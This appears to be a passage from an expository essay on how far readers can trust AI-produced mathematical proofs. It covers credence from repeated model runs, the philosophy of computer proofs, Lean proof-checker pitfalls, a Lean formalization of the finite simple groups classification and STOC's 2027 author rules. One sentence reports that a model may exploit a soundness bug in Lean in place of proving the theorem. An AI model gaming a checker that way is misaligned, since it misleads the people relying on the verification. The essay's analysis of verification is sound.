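If the developer instead reports all the runs and they agree, their agreement is evidence, but its strength depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes each time. The table again starts from 5 per cent. The second column treats every run as independent. The third assumes that on every run the model proves the same 90 per cent of true conjectures and wrongly reports proofs of the same 15 per cent of false ones. It also assumes that, for each remaining false conjecture, the model has a 6 per cent chance of reporting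 a proof in any one run.

| Runs that all announce a proof | Credence if runs are independent | Credence if runs share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 83% | 24% |
| 5 | 99% | 24% |

A single run is about equally informative whether or not runs share mistakes, because the overall error rates are almost the same. But when runs do share mistakes, a second run removes most of the random errors and further runs add almost nothing, because they all go wrong on the same conjectures. This probably happened in the 24 judgements where Nemotron models passed a refutable proof. A reader would learn more from a different model or a search for counterexamples, because either is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

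### Following the derivation

A reader who understands the subject can check the argument itself. Suppose the announced proofs of true conjectures are sound, and the reader accepts every sound proof but misses the fault in 30 per cent of faulty ones. If the proof in the first example seems right to this reader, their credence should rise from 19 to 44 per cent. If the model writes so persuasively that the reader misses the fault in 90 per cent of faulty proofs, their credence should rise only to 21 per cent.

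Seeing a chain of thought helps people detect wrong answers only if it affects their judgement of right and wrong answers differently, so an experiment has to measure how often people accept each kind. Suppose that people who see only a model's answers accept 60 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and that people who also see the reasoning accept 80 and 60 per cent. Those who see the reasoning accept more right answers, but the likelihood ratio of their acceptance is 1.33 instead of 2. An experiment that measured only how much people trusted the model would make this look like an improvement.

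Some conclusions are easy to check even when it is unclear how they were produced. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) discusses the case of cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. For points with eight coordinates, the largest known cap set had 496 points. Researchers had a language model write programs that generate cap sets, scored the results, and gave the model earlier programs to improve on. One program produced a cap set of 512 points. Any two points determine the third that would break the rule, so a checker needs to test only about 131,000 pairs. As with the seeds of the American elliptic curves, anyone can confirm the result without trusting the model.

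### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

Long before language models, philosophers disagreed about what people learn from a computer's mathematical work when they can't follow it. The dispute began with the four-colour theorem, which holds that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to checking 1,834 graphs. A supercomputer took more than a month to check them, and no one could go through the whole proof by hand.

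In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had made mathematics partly an empirical science. As Duede and Davey reconstruct it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

- Our knowledge of the theorem rests on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably produce true results.
- That premise is about the reliability of a piece of scientific equipment, so pure reason cannot establish it.
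- Knowledge that rests on an empirical premise is itself empirical.
- So our knowledge of the four-colour theorem is empirical.

The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Tymoczko's view that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", meaning through experience. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was not new, because mathematics had always been empirical in some sense. By Tymoczko's reasoning, a long calculation by hand also depends on a claim about the reliability of the person doing it.

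Tyler Burge rejected the argument's starting point in 1998, using an analogy with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may use a lemma she remembers proving that morning. The proof doesn't need the premise that her memory is reliable. If it did, mathematical papers would have to include claims about mathematicians' memories. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that for Burge memory is "purely preservative" in such cases. It keeps a conclusion available without adding to the case for it.

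Burge also distinguishes two kinds of good grounds for a belief, justification and entitlement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains that only justification requires a person to be able to cite reasons. In Burge's view, people are entitled to rely on memory unless they have reason to doubt it. He extends this to Appel and Haken's program, which did what they would have done by hand, in a way they completely understood. Their knowledge of its result could therefore be a priori, meaning that their grounds for it would not depend on experience. A fault in the computer would have removed the entitlement, but they did not first have to prove that there was none.

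An obvious objection is that people test computers before trusting them. Duede and Davey, who side with Burge, answer that the tests show only that the machine can carry out our reasoning, and that the reasoning supports the theorem. This answer is not entirely convincing, because nobody would accept a month of output from an untested program, though hardly anyone tests their memory before using it. Evidence of reliability seems to matter more for computers than the analogy with memory allows.

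Duede and Davey then conclude that Burge's argument does not cover neural networks. Burge had contrasted Appel and Haken's program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. The genius's record of success gives others inductive grounds for belief, but no a priori knowledge. A trained network is in the same position, because nobody can say what procedure it follows. Duede and Davey imagine a network that learns from examples to recognise which graphs need only four colours, and has never been wrong. If it classified all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colourable, we would have strong, but only inductive, grounds for believing the theorem.

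Duede and Davey's solution is to add a proof checker. A language model may find a proof in a way nobody understands, and the proof may be too long for anyone to read. But if the model writes it in a formal language, a simple program can verify each step exactly as a person would. They argue that our knowledge then comes from the checker, which we understand, and so can be a priori.

Their argument works as long as nobody has a reason to doubt the checker, but code written by AI gives readers such reasons. Xena mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof, and that a model may exploit such flaws instead of proving the theorem. A reader who knows this is no longer automatically entitled to trust the checker and needs evidence that nothing went wrong. Tymoczko's premise about reliability then matters again, though the doubt may be very small.

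The dispute between Burge and Tymoczko makes little difference to how confident a reader should be in a computer's result. Both sides accept that the result can be wrong, so a reader who wants to put a number on their confidence has to estimate how often such results are wrong. The dispute matters more when the program has no track record. On Burge's view, a reader who understands the program could trust it from the start, while on Tymoczko's view they would first need evidence that it works.

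### What a proof checker settles

Lean's final check depends on a small program called the kernel, which verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules. Lean (2026), a presentation on the software, lists several kernels besides the original, written by different people in different programming languages. If a proof passes several of them, a bug in one is unlikely to explain the result, though all of them would share any flaw in the underlying rules.

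Even if a proof passes the kernel, a reader still needs to know whether Lean compiled the file that contains the main theorem and whether the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes both checks. Anyone can add a false axiom or write "sorry" to skip a proof, but a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals either one.

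Compiling the code can itself be difficult. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician who writes Xena to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

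The hardest item on the checklist is whether the formal statement means what it should. Xena gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that leaves the statement true but makes it easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a proof of it.

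In the Erdős study, 50 of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions solved a problem that Erdős had not intended. Lean would have accepted all 63 if Aletheia had written them in Lean with the same misreadings. One of the misread problems, number 75, was not trivial, and the error came from Erdős himself, who had misstated it in a paper that the database copied accurately. In an online exchange about the study (Myers and Asher, 2026), Myers remarked that formalization could help separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 correct ones but could do little to show whether the results were interesting.

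Xena counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. A reader who knows only that one of these papers comes with Lean code should be at most 87 per cent confident that the code proves the main theorem.

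A reader can usually tell whether a formal statement matches the original claim by reading the statement, which is normally much shorter than the proof. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

### The classification of finite simple groups

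The largest proof that Lean has checked shows both the strengths and the limits of proof checking. It proves the classification theorem for finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Hardly anyone can have followed all of it, so most mathematicians who accepted the theorem must have relied largely on the track record of the people who wrote and refereed the articles.

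In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but the new proof had to depart notably from the published one in 34 places. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that the team found a problem in a published argument for this theorem and took another route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

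If a mathematician had known in advance that the published proof needed 34 such changes, and had given each an independent 1 per cent chance of being impossible, they would have been 71 per cent confident (0.99³⁴) that the whole proof could be repaired. The team managed all 34, which suggests that 1 per cent is not a serious underestimate, and that an error in a proof by experts is often a poor reason to doubt its conclusion. The same may not apply to a model's proofs, because an expert usually has other reasons to think the conclusion is true.

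The remaining question is whether the formal statement correctly expresses the classification theorem. Xena estimates that its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. AI wrote these definitions, and by mid-November the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

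This reasoning is sound for some errors. If the definition of a sporadic group described something else, that group would be missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and could have no valid proof. But if a definition were too broad, the list would include extra groups, and the claim would be weaker but still true. A proof doesn't rule out errors of this kind, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

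### Authors who have to explain their work

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without helping readers understand why. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) describes the philosopher Rav's view that a proof contains far more knowledge than the theorem it establishes, because mathematicians develop their ideas and methods in proofs. The paper predicts that AI will generate a great many obscure proofs and that proof checkers will confirm many of them.

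A research paper used to be some evidence that its authors had followed the argument, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. That evidence is now much weaker. STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The organisers were also worried about the number of submissions, which had been about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. They expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and the public list for that year has 1,665.

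Each author may now appear on at most five submissions, which are public and no longer anonymous. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how. Every submission also needs a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* specify a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main ideas, the technical difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing, but not to give the talk.

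The video is evidence about whether at least one author has followed the derivation. It is only indirect evidence about whether the theorem is true, because an author who understands an argument has had a better chance of noticing its mistakes. The rules partly separate the two questions by requiring the paper to contain all the proofs and forbidding the video from correcting an error or supplying a missing step. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. A submission with a correct, machine-checked proof could therefore fail because none of its authors can explain the proof.
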